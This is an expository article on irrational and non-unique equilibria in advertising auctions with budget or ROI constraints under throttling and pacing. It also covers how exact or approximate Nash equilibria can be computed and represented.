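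Irrational equilibria can occur in these auctions alongside rational ones. Suppose that three bidders have value 0 or 1 with equal probability and may bid 0 or 3/4. If a is the probability that a rival bids 0, a bidder with value 1 is indifferent when a² = (1 + a + a²)/4, or 3a² − a − 1 = 0. This gives a = (1 + √13)/6, so in this equilibrium a bidder with value 1 bids 0 with probability (√13 − 2)/3, or about 0.535. The auction also has two rational equilibria, one in which everyone bids 0 and one in which every bidder with value 1 bids 3/4.

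## Which advertising auctions force irrational outcomes, and which do not?

When someone opens a web page or runs a search, the platform sells the ad space in an auction that takes milliseconds. Advertisers cannot bid by hand at that speed, so software bids for them. An advertiser tells the software what a click is worth and sets a spending limit, and the software estimates how likely each user is to click. The unknowns in an equilibrium of such a market are the software's settings.

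The spending limit is either a budget, which caps an advertiser's average spending per auction, or a return-on-investment (ROI) constraint, which requires that an advertiser pay no more in total than the total value of what it wins.

The software also has two ways of controlling spending. Throttling means entering each auction with a chosen probability and leaving the bid unchanged. Pacing means entering every auction but multiplying all the advertiser's bids by one number, the pacing multiplier. Either way, the software holds back only if the limit binds, so an advertiser with a budget who holds back must spend exactly that budget. An equilibrium is a list of settings that satisfies this rule for every advertiser at once.

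### Throttling under the first-price rule

*Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2021) gives an example with two buyers and two goods, where each good is a type of user. The paper weights each bid by how often that type of user appears, so we can treat both goods as sold every time.

| | Bid on good 1 | Bid on good 2 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
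| Buyer 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Let s and t be the probabilities that buyers 1 and 2 enter. Buyer 1 wins good 1 whenever it enters, but wins good 2 only if buyer 2 stays out, so it pays 2s + 2s(1 − t) on average. Similarly, buyer 2 pays 3t + t(1 − s).

Neither buyer can enter every time. Buyer 2 would spend at least 3. Buyer 1 would spend 2 on good 1 alone, so it could stay within its budget only if buyer 2 also entered every time. Both buyers therefore hold back and spend their budgets exactly:

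s(4 − 2t) = 2 and t(4 − s) = 1.

The first equation gives s = 1/(2 − t). Substituting this into the second and multiplying by 2 − t gives t(7 − 4t) = 2 − t, or

2t² − 4t + 1 = 0.

So buyer 2 enters with probability t = 1 − √2/2, about 0.293, and buyer 1 enters with probability s = 2 − √2, about 0.586. Buyer 1 spends 2(2 − √2)(1 + √2/2) = (2 − √2)(2 + √2) = 2, and buyer 2 spends (1 − √2/2)(2 + √2) = 1, as required.

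The paper prints a different equation, 4t² − 7t + 1 = 0, with the solution (7 − √33)/8, or about 0.157. This is an arithmetic error from leaving the right-hand side at 1 when clearing the fraction. With that probability, buyer 2 would spend only about 0.54 of its budget of 1. The example still works because the correct solution is also irrational.

Two buyers are enough to force an irrational outcome here, whereas a game given by a payoff table needs at least three players. This is because a budget equation covers a buyer's total spending, so it contains the product of the two buyers' entry probabilities.

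Chen and colleagues also prove that a throttling equilibrium under the first-price rule always exists and is unique. If one buyer enters more often, the others win less often and pay less. Take two lists of entry probabilities that both keep everyone within budget, and give each buyer the larger of its two probabilities. The new list also keeps everyone within budget, because each buyer's probability comes from one of the two lists and its rivals enter at least as often as in that list. So there is a largest list that keeps everyone within budget. It is an equilibrium because if any buyer could enter slightly more often and stay within budget, the list would not be the largest.

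Suppose there were another equilibrium. It would also be affordable, so some buyers would enter less often than in the largest list, and the rest would enter equally often. The buyers who enter less often hold back, so they spend their whole budgets. In the largest list they would together pay strictly more, which they cannot afford, so there is no other equilibrium.

Uniqueness makes it easy to construct examples of higher degree. Suppose n buyers bid for n goods. The bids on each good are n, n − 1, …, 1, and every buyer makes each of these bids on exactly one good. Each buyer has a budget of n − 1. If everyone stays out with probability z, each buyer pays an average of

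(1 − z)(n + (n − 1)z + … + zⁿ⁻¹) = n − z − z² − … − zⁿ.

Setting this equal to n − 1 gives z + z² + … + zⁿ = 1. This is the jump-point equation of the first-price auction with n + 1 bidders and allowed bids of 0 and 1/2, so z is an algebraic number of degree n. With five buyers, whose bids are the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and whose budgets are 4, z cannot be written using radicals. No other equilibrium exists, so the outcome must be irrational.

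### Throttling under the second-price rule

Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the second-highest bid among the buyers who entered, or nothing if no one else entered. Chen and colleagues give an example with three buyers and four goods. A dash means the buyer does not bid.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Buyer 2 | – | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
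| Buyer 3 | 1 | – | 2 | – | unlimited |

Buyer 3 always enters. Buyer 1 pays 1 for good 1 whenever it enters, and pays 1 for good 2 if buyer 2 also enters. Buyer 2 pays 2 for good 3 whenever it enters, and pays 1 for good 4 if buyer 1 also enters.

If buyer 2 always entered, it would spend at least 2. If buyer 1 always entered, it could stay within budget only if buyer 2 never entered, but then buyer 2 would spend nothing and would have to enter every time. So both hold back, and

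s + st = 1 and 2t + st = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = 2t, which leads to 2t² + 2t − 1 = 0. The solution is t = (√3 − 1)/2, about 0.366, and s = √3 − 1, about 0.732. These values are irrational even though each good receives only two bids.

The uniqueness proof fails under this rule because a rival who enters more often can raise the price a buyer pays. Suppose buyer 1 bids 2 on good 1 and 1 on good 2, buyer 2 bids 1 on good 1 and 2 on good 2, and each has a budget of 1/2. If they enter with probabilities s and t, each pays 1 exactly when both enter, so any s and t with st = 1/2 form an equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are rational, such as s = 3/4 and t = 2/3, and others are irrational, such as s = t = √2/2.

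Throttling equilibria are also Nash equilibria of a game in which each buyer chooses an entry probability, values every good at more than it bids, and treats overspending as infinitely bad. Such a buyer always wants to enter as often as its budget allows. Chen and colleagues, who explain this connection, also show that entry probabilities that nearly satisfy the budget rule can be far from the exact equilibrium.

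### Why pacing under a budget always allows a rational equilibrium

Suppose the two buyers in the first-price example pace their bids instead. If buyer 1's multiplier is 3/4 and buyer 2's is 1/2, buyer 1 bids 3/2 on both goods, while buyer 2 bids 1/2 on good 1 and 3/2 on good 2. Buyer 1 wins good 1 and pays 3/2. The buyers tie on good 2, so the equilibrium must also specify each buyer's share, meaning the probability of winning it. Buyer 1 gets a share of 1/3 and pays 1/2 on average, and buyer 2 gets 2/3 and pays 1 on average. Both spend exactly their budgets, and the multipliers, shares and payments are all rational.

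To find these numbers, let p be buyer 1's bid on each good, which is also the price of each, and let x be buyer 1's share of good 2. The budget equations are p + xp = 2 and (1 − x)p = 1. Since x appears only in the product xp, we can replace that product with q, the amount buyer 1 spends on good 2. This gives the linear equations p + q = 2 and p − q = 1.

This works in general. For the second-price rule, the conditions for a pacing equilibrium in terms of multipliers and spending are as follows.

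- The buyers' spending on each good adds up to its price, which is the second-highest bid after pacing.
- Only buyers who make the highest bid on a good spend money on it.
- No buyer spends more than their budget.
- A buyer whose multiplier is below 1 spends the whole budget.

Each bid is a fixed value times the buyer's unknown multiplier. If we fix which bids are highest and second-highest on each good and which buyers have a multiplier of 1, all the equilibrium conditions are linear in the multipliers and the spending. Since an equilibrium exists, a rational one also exists, by the same argument as for two-player games. A buyer's share of a good is their spending on it divided by its price. If the price is zero, the good can be divided in any way among the highest bidders.

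Vincent Conitzer and co-authors first proved that a second-price pacing equilibrium exists, using a limit of smoothed games. A limit of rational numbers can be irrational, so their proof does not settle whether a rational equilibrium exists. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2023), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, proved that a rational equilibrium always exists and can be written in a number of bits polynomial in the input size. They start from an approximate equilibrium, in which buyers who bid slightly less than the highest bid may also receive part of a good. They then round it so that only the highest bidders share a good, and remove the remaining error with a linear program.

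The substitution of spending for shares comes from the shorter proof by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues in their paper on problems with exact rational solutions. They define a function that takes a list of multipliers and spending and returns a new one. For each good, a linear program assigns the spending to the highest bidders. Each buyer's multiplier rises by the amount left in the budget or falls by the amount overspent, but never goes above 1 or below a small positive limit. The function's fixed points are the equilibria, and at least one is rational because the function is piecewise linear. With shares as variables, the function would not be piecewise linear, because it would have to multiply them by prices.

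The second throttling example also has a rational outcome under pacing. If buyers 1 and 2 both use a multiplier of 1/2, they tie with buyer 3 on goods 1 and 3. Buyer 1 takes half of good 1 at a price of 1 and wins good 2 at a price of 1/2. Buyer 2 takes a quarter of good 3 at a price of 2 and wins good 4 at a price of 1/2, so buyers 1 and 2 each spend 1.

Under the first-price rule, where the price is the highest bid, the pacing multipliers are unique. Under the second-price rule, there can be several equilibria, for example when buyer 1 values two goods at 4 and 1, buyer 2 values them at 1 and 4, and each has a budget of 3/4.

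| Buyer 1's multiplier | Buyer 2's multiplier | Division of the goods | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | each buyer wins the good it values at 4 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | buyer 1 wins good 1 and a quarter of good 2 | 5/4 |
| 1/4 | 1 | buyer 2 wins good 2 and a quarter of good 1 | 5/4 |

In the second equilibrium, buyer 1 spends only 1/2, which the rule allows because buyer 1's multiplier is 1. All three equilibria are rational, though finding an equilibrium in a large second-price market is PPAD-complete.

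### Return-on-investment constraints

A buyer with an ROI constraint wants to win as much value as possible without paying more than that value in total, so winning one good cheaply lets it overpay for another. Its multiplier is at least 1, because bidding its values can never break the constraint. The multiplier rises until total payments equal total value or the multiplier reaches a large cap A.

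Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example under the second-price rule in which every equilibrium is irrational. Buyer 1 values three goods at 1, 0 and 1, and buyer 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2. The cap is greater than 4. Each buyer gets one good for free, which gives it a surplus of 1 to spend on good 3.

The buyers must tie on good 3. If buyer 2 won it outright, buyer 1 would pay nothing and still have its surplus, so buyer 1's multiplier would be A. Buyer 2 would then pay more than 4 for goods worth 3. If buyer 1 won it outright, buyer 2's multiplier would be A, and buyer 1 would pay more than 8 for goods worth 2.

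Let p be the tied bid, which is also the price, and let x be buyer 1's share of good 3. Both constraints hold with equality, because otherwise one of the multipliers would have to be A, which again leads to a contradiction. So

px = 1 + x and p(1 − x) = 1 + 2(1 − x).

These give x = 1/(p − 1) and 1 − x = 1/(p − 2). The shares add up to 1, so p² − 5p + 5 = 0. Buyer 2's multiplier is p/2 and must be at least 1, so p is the larger root, (5 + √5)/2, or about 3.618. The multipliers are about 3.618 for buyer 1 and 1.809 for buyer 2. Buyer 1 gets 38.2% of good 3 and buyer 2 gets 61.8%, at a price well above what it is worth to either of them.

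Using spending instead of shares as the variables does not help here, because it replaces products in the payments with quotients in the values. If q is the amount buyer 1 spends on good 3, the value it wins depends on its share, q/p, so its constraint becomes q = 1 + q/p. A budget constraint avoids this problem because it does not involve the value won.

The example does not depend on a special choice of values. If buyer 2 values good 3 at v instead of 2, and the cap is large enough, the same steps give

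p² − (3 + v)p + 1 + 2v = 0,

whose solution contains √((v − 1)² + 4). This is irrational for every whole number v greater than 1, because no two positive squares differ by 4. If v = 5/2, however, the square root is 5/2, the price is 4, and the shares are 1/3 and 2/3.

ROI equilibria need not be unique either. Suppose a single good is worth 2 to buyer 1 and 1 to buyer 2. Buyer 2 wins nothing and pays nothing, so its constraint holds with equality whatever it bids. Any multiplier for buyer 2 from 1 to 2 gives an equilibrium in which buyer 1 wins, and each gives a different price.

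First-price auctions do not force irrational outcomes. A buyer with multiplier m pays m times the value it wins, so a buyer who wins anything must use a multiplier of 1. Everyone bidding their values is therefore an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, each good sells for the highest value any buyer places on it, although buyers who win nothing may use larger multipliers.

### Sponsored shopping

In the markets above, the platform sells each good separately, but a shopper who searches for a phone sees several sponsored products at once, and the same retailer may have promoted more than one. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (Hansen, Li and Nie, 2026) studies the generalized second-price (GSP) auction for this setting. The platform ranks all items by bid and gives higher-ranked items better slots. For each click on an item, its bidder pays the highest bid ranked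 below it that belongs to a different bidder. Each bidder has one multiplier for all of its items, and if bids tie, an equilibrium also specifies the probability of each possible ranking.

Budget pacing can be irrational in this auction. In the following example, the platform displays all six items, and each gets the same number of clicks.

| Bidder | Values of its items | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 and 1 | 100 |
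| 2 | 2000, 300 and 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 1000 |

Bidder 3 can never spend its budget, so it bids 10. Bidder 1 either spends 100, which requires bidding almost 100 or more on its best item, or has a multiplier of 1 and bids 1000. Bidder 2 cannot rank its best item above either bid, because it would then pay far more than 30.

Suppose instead that bidder 2's best item always ranks below bidder 1's. Then only bidder 3's bid of 10 and bidder 1's bid of at most 1 on its second item can set a price for bidder 2. To spend 30, bidder 2 would have to pay 10 for each of the three items, so it would have to bid 10 on the item worth 10, which requires a multiplier of 1. If it spends less than 30, its multiplier must also be 1. In both cases it bids 2000 on its best item, which then ranks above bidder 1's, contradicting the assumption.

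The two best items must therefore tie. If bidder 1's multiplier is a, then bidder 2's is a/2 and both bid 1000a. Let x be the probability that bidder 1's item ranks first. The bidders' total payments depend on the ranking.

| | Bidder 1's best item first | Bidder 2's best item first |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 pays | 1000a | 150a |
| Bidder 2 pays | 20 + a | 10 + 1001a |

For example, when bidder 1's item ranks first, the next two items both belong to bidder 2, and each pays bidder 3's bid of 10. Setting the average payments equal to the budgets gives

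- 1000ax + 150a(1 − x) = 100
- (20 + a)x + (10 + 1001a)(1 − x) = 30.

Eliminating a leaves 85x² − 1155x + 971 = 0. The only root between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.900, which gives a ≈ 0.109, and the exact values of both are irrational.

In separate second-price auctions, whoever wins a tied good pays the tied bid, so only the product of share and price matters. Here the ranking also determines whether bidder 2 pays 10 or 20 to stay above bidder 3. Substituting y = ax turns the second equation into 10x + 1001a − 1000y = 20, which has x as a separate term. The two linear equations have three unknowns, so they do not determine them without the condition y = ax.

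Hansen and colleagues also construct an example with ROI constraints. It has more bidders, and again the platform displays every item.

- Bidder 1 has items worth 1000 and 1.
- Bidder 2 has items worth 2000 and 10.
- A group of 4,999 bidders each have one item worth 4998.
- Two more bidders each have one item worth 5.

The large group bids just over 4998, so bidders 1 and 2 cannot compete with it without paying more than their items are worth. As in the budget example, their best items tie at 1000a. The two bidders with items worth 5 also tie with each other. One of them pays the tied bid, and the other pays bidder 1's bid of a on its second item. Together they must pay 10, so they both bid 10 − a. The constraints of bidders 1 and 2 are then

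- 1000ax + 5a(1 − x) = 1001
- (10 − a)(1 + x) + 1000a(1 − x) = 2010.

Eliminating x gives 999,010a² − 2,992,051a + 10,010 = 0. Since a must be at least 1, it is the larger root, about 2.992, and x is about 0.331. Both are again irrational.

With one slot and one item per bidder, GSP is a second-price auction, so the one-good ROI example shows that GSP equilibria need not be unique either. The same is true with budgets. For example, if the items are worth 2 and 1 and both budgets are 1, bidder 2 bids 1, bidder 1 wins and pays 1, and bidder 1 can choose any multiplier from 1/2 to 1 in equilibrium.

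The table compares the eight combinations of auction rule, spending limit and control method.

| Auction rule | Limit and method | Always a rational equilibrium? | Always unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Budget, throttling | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Budget, throttling | No | No |
| First-price | Budget, pacing | Yes | Yes (multipliers) |
| Second-price | Budget, pacing | Yes | No |
| First-price | ROI, pacing | Yes | Prices only |
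| Second-price | ROI, pacing | No | No |
| GSP sponsored shopping | Budget, pacing | No | No |
| GSP sponsored shopping | ROI, pacing | No | No |

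## What can a computer return when the exact equilibrium is irrational?

A computer cannot print every digit of an irrational probability, but it can return an exact finite description of the number or fractions in its place. The fractions may form an epsilon-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount epsilon (ε) by deviating. Or they may form a strong approximation, in which every fraction lies within a chosen distance of the corresponding number in some exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) stress this difference in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* because an epsilon-equilibrium, which corresponds to what they call a weak approximation, can be far from every exact equilibrium.

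### An exact code

A computer can represent an algebraic number exactly by returning a polynomial and an interval that contains only one of the polynomial's roots. In the √13 game, player 3's probability is the root of y² + 3y − 1 between 0 and 1. The computer can then answer questions about the number using exact arithmetic with fractions. For example, the polynomial increases across this interval and equals −1/100 at 3/10, so the probability is greater than 3/10. Repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half that contains the root gives the probability's binary digits one by one.

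| Test point | Value of the polynomial | Position of the root | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/4 | below | 0 |
| 1/4 | −3/16 | above | 1 |
| 3/8 | 17/64 | below | 0 |
| 5/16 | 9/256 | below | 0 |
| 9/32 | −79/1024 | above | 1 |

The probability therefore starts 0.01001 in binary.

A single code can represent a whole equilibrium. In the √13 game, the code for x₃ is enough, because the other two probabilities are (2 − x₃)/3 and 1/(2 − x₃). Orzech and Rinard give a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each probability in their four-player game, but the code for x₄ and formulas for the other three probabilities contain the same information.

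These codes can become long. In Orzech and Rinard's five-player game, the polynomials have degree 26 and coefficients of about ten digits, so each probability takes up to about 270 digits, although all 160 payoffs are 0, 1 or 2. Adding actions has a similar effect to adding players. For three players with k actions each, the limit on the degree is the sum of the cubes of the binomial coefficients C(k − 1, 0), C(k − 1, 1), …, C(k − 1, k − 1). For eleven actions, the limit is 38,165,260, while the payoff table has only 3,993 entries.

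### Drawing an action with exactly the right probability

A player who knows the binary digits of a probability can choose an action with exactly that probability by flipping a fair coin. The player counts heads as 0 and tails as 1, and compares each flip with the corresponding digit until the two differ. If the flip that differs is 0, the player chooses the first action, and if it is 1, the second. In the √13 game, the digits of Player 3's probability begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, so the flips 0, 0 lead to the first action and the flips 0, 1, 1 lead to the second.

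The coin flips first differ from the binary digits at position k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the player then takes the first action only if that digit is 1. The probability of the first action is therefore the sum of 1/2ᵏ over all positions k where the digit is 1, which is exactly the number the digits represent. The player needs two flips on average, and about one draw in a million needs more than 20.

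With more than two actions, the player divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per action and flips a coin until the digits so far determine which piece the random number is in. In the win-lose game with √5, player 3's pieces end at about 0.405, 0.75 and 1. If the first two flips are both 1, the random number is at least 0.75, so player 3 chooses the third action.

Orzech and Rinard consider exact sampling difficult for the players because it requires arithmetic of unlimited precision and the polynomials can be huge. Unlimited precision is rarely a burden in practice, since a typical draw uses only a couple of digits. Rational probabilities can raise the same issue, because a fraction such as 1/3 also has infinitely many binary digits. The laborious part is finding the polynomial.

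### Fractions that leave little to gain

Every game has an epsilon-equilibrium made up of short fractions. Take an exact equilibrium of a game with n players, m actions each, and payoffs between 0 and 1. Round every probability up or down to a multiple of 1/N, so that each player's probabilities still add up to 1 and zeros stay zero. The rounding moves at most m/(2N) of each opponent's probability between actions, so it changes the expected payoff of any action by at most D = (n − 1)m/(2N). Every action in a player's support earned the maximum before the rounding, so it now earns at least the old maximum minus D. No action earns more than the old maximum plus D, so no player can gain more than 2D = (n − 1)m/N by switching actions.

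For ten players with two actions each and ε = 0.001, N = 18,000 is enough, so the denominators of the probabilities have at most 15 binary digits. The exact probabilities in such a game can be algebraic numbers of degree 1,334,961. In the √13 game, if the probabilities are rounded to 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303, player 2 can gain the most by changing strategy, about 0.0003.

The same idea works for the three-bidder auction with allowed bids of 0 and 1/2, whose exact jump point is (√5 − 1)/2. Suppose all bidders switch at a = 0.618 instead. A bidder with a value just above 0.618 bids 1/2 but would gain (1 − a − a²)/6, or about 0.0000127, by bidding 0 instead. This gain shrinks as the value rises, and bidders with values below 0.618 already do best by bidding 0. So no bidder can gain more than 0.000013 by changing their bid.

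Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that checking the jump points is always enough, because a bidder's expected payoff from each bid is linear in the bidder's value. Their method also adds rivals one at a time and tracks only the probability of each number of ties, so it doesn't have to list every combination of rivals who might tie. With 20 bidders, this takes about 200 steps per bid, compared with 524,288 combinations.

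The rounding argument starts from an exact equilibrium, so it does not explain how to find the fractions. Herbert Scarf published a method for finding them in 1967. *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2007) summarises it. Scarf's method divides the set of possible strategies into small cells and labels each corner with a coordinate that the adjustment rule does not increase. Sperner's lemma guarantees that some cell has every label among its corners, and the method follows a path to such a cell. If the cells are small enough, the rule barely moves any point in that cell.

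In one dimension, a cell with every label must contain an exact fixed point. For example, f(x) = (x + 2)/(x + 1) moves 1.4 up to about 1.417 and 1.5 down to 1.4, so it has a fixed point between them, at √2. In higher dimensions, a cell with every label need not contain a fixed point, or even be near one.

### Small gains far from any equilibrium

Chen and colleagues show how far apart the two kinds of approximation can be in a throttling market. They call a list of entry probabilities δ-approximate if every buyer stays within budget and every buyer who spends less than a 1 − δ fraction of their budget enters with probability at least 1 − δ.

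One example is a first-price auction for one good, with bids of 2 and 1. For δ = 0.1, buyer 1 has a budget of 3.6 and buyer 2 has 1/180, or about 0.0056. Buyer 1 can never spend more than 2, so in an exact equilibrium it always enters. Buyer 2 then never wins and spends nothing, so it must always enter too. The only exact equilibrium is therefore (1, 1).

The pair (0.9, 0.05) also passes the approximate test. Buyer 1 pays 1.8 on average, well below its budget, but the test allows this because it enters with probability 0.9. Buyer 2 wins only when it enters and buyer 1 stays out, so it pays 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 on average. This is exactly 90% of its budget, so the test sets no lower limit on its entry probability, which is still 0.95 away from the exact value.

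Chen and colleagues' algorithm for first-price throttling, which runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/δ, can end up at such a point. In this example, it starts with entry probabilities of 0.9 and 1/360, then repeatedly divides buyer 2's probability by 0.9 until buyer 2 spends at least 90% of its budget. It stops after 28 steps at about (0.9, 0.053).

A stricter test would help in this auction. If δ is less than 1/181, buyer 1 must enter with probability at least 1 − δ. Buyer 2 can then pay at most δ, which is less than a 1 − δ fraction of its budget, so the test also requires buyer 2 to enter with probability at least 1 − δ. However, for any given δ, Chen and colleagues can make the test fail by giving buyer 2 a smaller budget, so no single δ works for every auction.

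### How small epsilon must be

For any one game, every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact equilibrium if ε is small enough. Otherwise there would be a sequence of ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero, that all stayed at least some fixed distance from every exact equilibrium. Some of them would converge to a limit where no player could gain by changing strategy, so the limit would be an exact equilibrium, which is a contradiction. But we can't tell from this argument how small ε must be.

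The following chain of players shows that it may have to be extremely small. The first two players, B₀ and C₀, each play their first action with probability 1/2 in equilibrium. In each later pair, Bₖ and Cₖ both play their first action with probability p, the product of the previous pair's probabilities. They copy p in the same way as the two copying players that Orzech and Rinard add to their games, and the first pair can use the same rule with p = 1/2. Each pair's probability is therefore the square of the previous pair's, giving 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. After ten squarings, the probability is 1/2¹⁰²⁴, or about 5.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹.

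Finally, add a player who earns 1 by playing first if B₁₀ plays first, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, this player plays first with certainty. But playing second lowers their expected payoff by only ε = 1/2¹⁰²⁴, so the profile in which they play second and everyone else plays their exact probabilities is an epsilon-equilibrium for that ε. One of its probabilities is 0 where the exact value is 1. All the exact probabilities here are rational, so irrational numbers do not cause this problem. The game has only 23 players, and each player's payoffs depend on at most three others, but the exact fractions need more than a thousand binary digits.

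Etessami and Yannakakis prove that an approximate equilibrium can also be far from every exact one in games with few players. For every n, there is a four-player game with a description of length proportional to n and an ε-equilibrium at distance 1 from every exact equilibrium, where ε is about 1/2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c > 0. This is the largest possible distance, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With three players, the distance is still almost 1. To guarantee that an ε-equilibrium of such a game is close to an exact one, ε must be so small that writing it in binary takes exponentially many digits. In 2007 they conjectured that this is essentially the worst case.

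Two-player games require much less precision. Etessami and Yannakakis show that for every two-player game and every distance δ, there is an ε such that every ε-equilibrium is within δ of an exact equilibrium, and the number of bits needed to write ε is polynomial in the number needed to write δ and the game.

Conversely, a strong approximation is always an ε-equilibrium for a suitable ε, because small changes in the probabilities have only small effects on expected payoffs. But if we know only that an exact probability is within 10⁻⁹ of 1/2, we still do not know its first binary digit, and if we know only that it is within 10⁻⁹ of 0, we do not know whether the player uses the action at all.

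For rational equilibria, a good enough approximation determines the exact answer. In Nash's two-by-two game, for example, the column player's probability has a denominator of at most 20. Two different fractions with such denominators are at least 1/380 apart, so if 0.412 is within 1/800 of the probability, the probability must be 7/17. Enough correct digits of an irrational algebraic number also determine its polynomial if we have limits on the polynomial's degree and coefficients, and an algorithm by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász can recover the polynomial from those digits.

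### Solving the equations support by support

With three or more players, a computer can still try every combination of supports, as with two players, but each combination gives polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Three players with two actions each have 27 combinations, and three players with three actions each have 343.

In a two-player game, the main difficulty is finding the right supports, because linear programming can then compute the probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis show that in three-player games, approximating the probabilities can be hard even when we know that the game has a single equilibrium and that every player uses every action in it.

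Elimination is one of the two main ways to solve the equations. It removes the unknowns one at a time, as in the √13 game, and ends with a polynomial in a single unknown. This produces an exact code, but the polynomial can be very long.

Homotopy continuation, the method used in the software package HomotopyContinuation.jl, produces decimals instead. It starts from a similar system whose solutions are known, such as the factored three-player system with solutions at 1/3 and 2/3. It then gradually changes the coefficients into those of the target game and follows each solution in small steps, usually through complex numbers so that the paths do not meet. For the √13 game, one path ends at the equilibrium and the other at the conjugate solution, which is not an equilibrium.

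### Searching with yes-or-no questions

A different method always gives a strong approximation. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that asking whether a game has an equilibrium with every probability within given limits amounts to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which known algorithms can decide. We can start with the full range from 0 to 1 for every probability, cut one range in half, and ask whether the lower half still contains an equilibrium. If it does not, the upper half must. For three players with two actions each, 30 questions narrow all three probabilities to ranges of width 1/1024.

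These algorithms need only a polynomial amount of memory, but they may take exponential time. The running time depends mainly on the number of unknowns. If the numbers of players and actions are fixed, it is polynomial in the length of the payoffs and the number of digits we want. For larger games the method is mostly of theoretical interest. In 2007, Etessami and Yannakakis listed as an open question whether any algorithm both guarantees closeness to an exact equilibrium and performs reasonably well in practice.

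### Proving that an exact equilibrium is nearby

After a fast numerical method returns decimals, one can sometimes prove that an exact equilibrium lies close to them.

In the three-bidder auction, if both rivals use jump point a, the best response is to use jump point g(a) = 1/2 + a²/(2 + 2a). The slope of g is at most 3/8 between 1/2 and 1, so applying g to any two points in this range multiplies the distance between them by at most 3/8. For a = 0.618, the best response is about 0.6180235, which is 0.0000235 above a. Let d be the distance from 0.618 to the exact jump point. Since g maps the exact jump point to itself, d is at most 0.0000235 + 3d/8. This shows that d is less than 0.00004 without using the exact solution. The actual distance is about 0.000034.

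Functions that shrink distances in this way are called contractions. If a contraction shrinks distances fast enough, a weak approximation is also a strong one. Etessami and Yannakakis use this fact for the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in which two players with opposite interests play a series of games and their choices affect which game comes next. The value of such a game can be irrational, but Scarf's method still approximates it.

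Nash's adjustment rule is not a contraction in general, so for other games we can use an interval version of Newton's method. It takes a small box around the numerical solution and applies a Newton step to the whole box, rounding outwards. If the result lies strictly inside the original box, the box contains exactly one solution of the indifference conditions. We then check that, throughout the box, every probability is positive and every unused action has a strictly lower payoff than those in the support. If an unused action ties exactly with those in the support, or if solutions coincide, this test fails at any precision.

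When elimination has already produced a polynomial in one variable, a computer can find an interval containing a root by checking where the polynomial changes sign. In Orzech and Rinard's four-player game, the polynomial for x₄ has opposite signs at 0.3200 and 0.3201, so it has a root between them. The formula for x₁ then gives a value between 0.5291 and 0.5295, and the formulas for x₂ and x₃ give intervals in the same way.

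### What Gambit does

Gambit offers several methods for the user to choose from. For two-player games, it can compute in exact fractions. For games with more players, its "enumpoly" method goes through the possible supports and divides the space of strategies into smaller and smaller cells until each contains at most one solution. The method reports solutions as decimals, so its answer for the √601 example does not include the underlying quadratic equation.

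Gambit's "simpdiv" method, which derives from Scarf's, follows a path through a grid of strategies with rational probabilities. It then refines the grid and repeats until it reaches an epsilon-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small tolerance by switching strategies. Another method, "logit", starts with players who choose at random and follows the equilibrium as they respond more and more accurately to differences in payoffs.

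### Algorithms for first-price auctions

First-price auctions have more structure than general games, and several special cases have efficient algorithms. The table covers auctions with continuous values.

| Auction | Year | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values, fixed numbers of bidders and bids | 2021 | epsilon-equilibrium close to an exact one | polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy |
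| Affiliated values, with a fixed number of bidders or with symmetric bidders | 2025 | epsilon-equilibrium | polynomial for any fixed ε, but possibly exponential in 1/ε |
| Independent values from one distribution, finitely many bids | 2026 | epsilon-equilibrium | polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy |
| Independent values from one distribution, any bid allowed | 2026 | exact equilibrium | polynomial |

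The first and last rows assume that polynomials on finitely many intervals describe the distributions.

The 2021 algorithm by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues is a version of the support method. It tries every way to assign the jump points to the intervals of the distributions, and every way some jump points might coincide. Each case gives a system of polynomial inequalities, and a method by Grigor'ev and Vorobjov finds a point close to an exact solution if one exists. Small errors in this point might put the jump points in the wrong order or make someone bid more than their value, so the algorithm then moves the point back into the allowed range, which does not increase its distance from the exact equilibrium. With K intervals, n bidders and m bids, there are up to K^(n(m−1)) assignments, so the algorithm is practical only when n and m are small.

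The 2025 paper by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues allows affiliated (positively correlated) values. One of its two approaches removes most of the allowed bids, keeping the highest and leaving gaps of at most γ between those that remain. A bidder who would prefer a removed bid can use the next one up, which wins at least as often and costs at most γ more. An equilibrium of the smaller auction is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium of the original with ε = γ. For γ = 0.05, about 20 bids are enough, even if the original auction allowed thousands. However, the number of unknowns grows with 1/γ, and solving the polynomial system takes time exponential in that number.

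The 2025 paper's other approach allows every bid and uses a formula from economics for the equilibrium with symmetric bidders. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that this approach's running time depends much less on ε, but its accuracy also depends on the density of the values and the gaps between the allowed bids.

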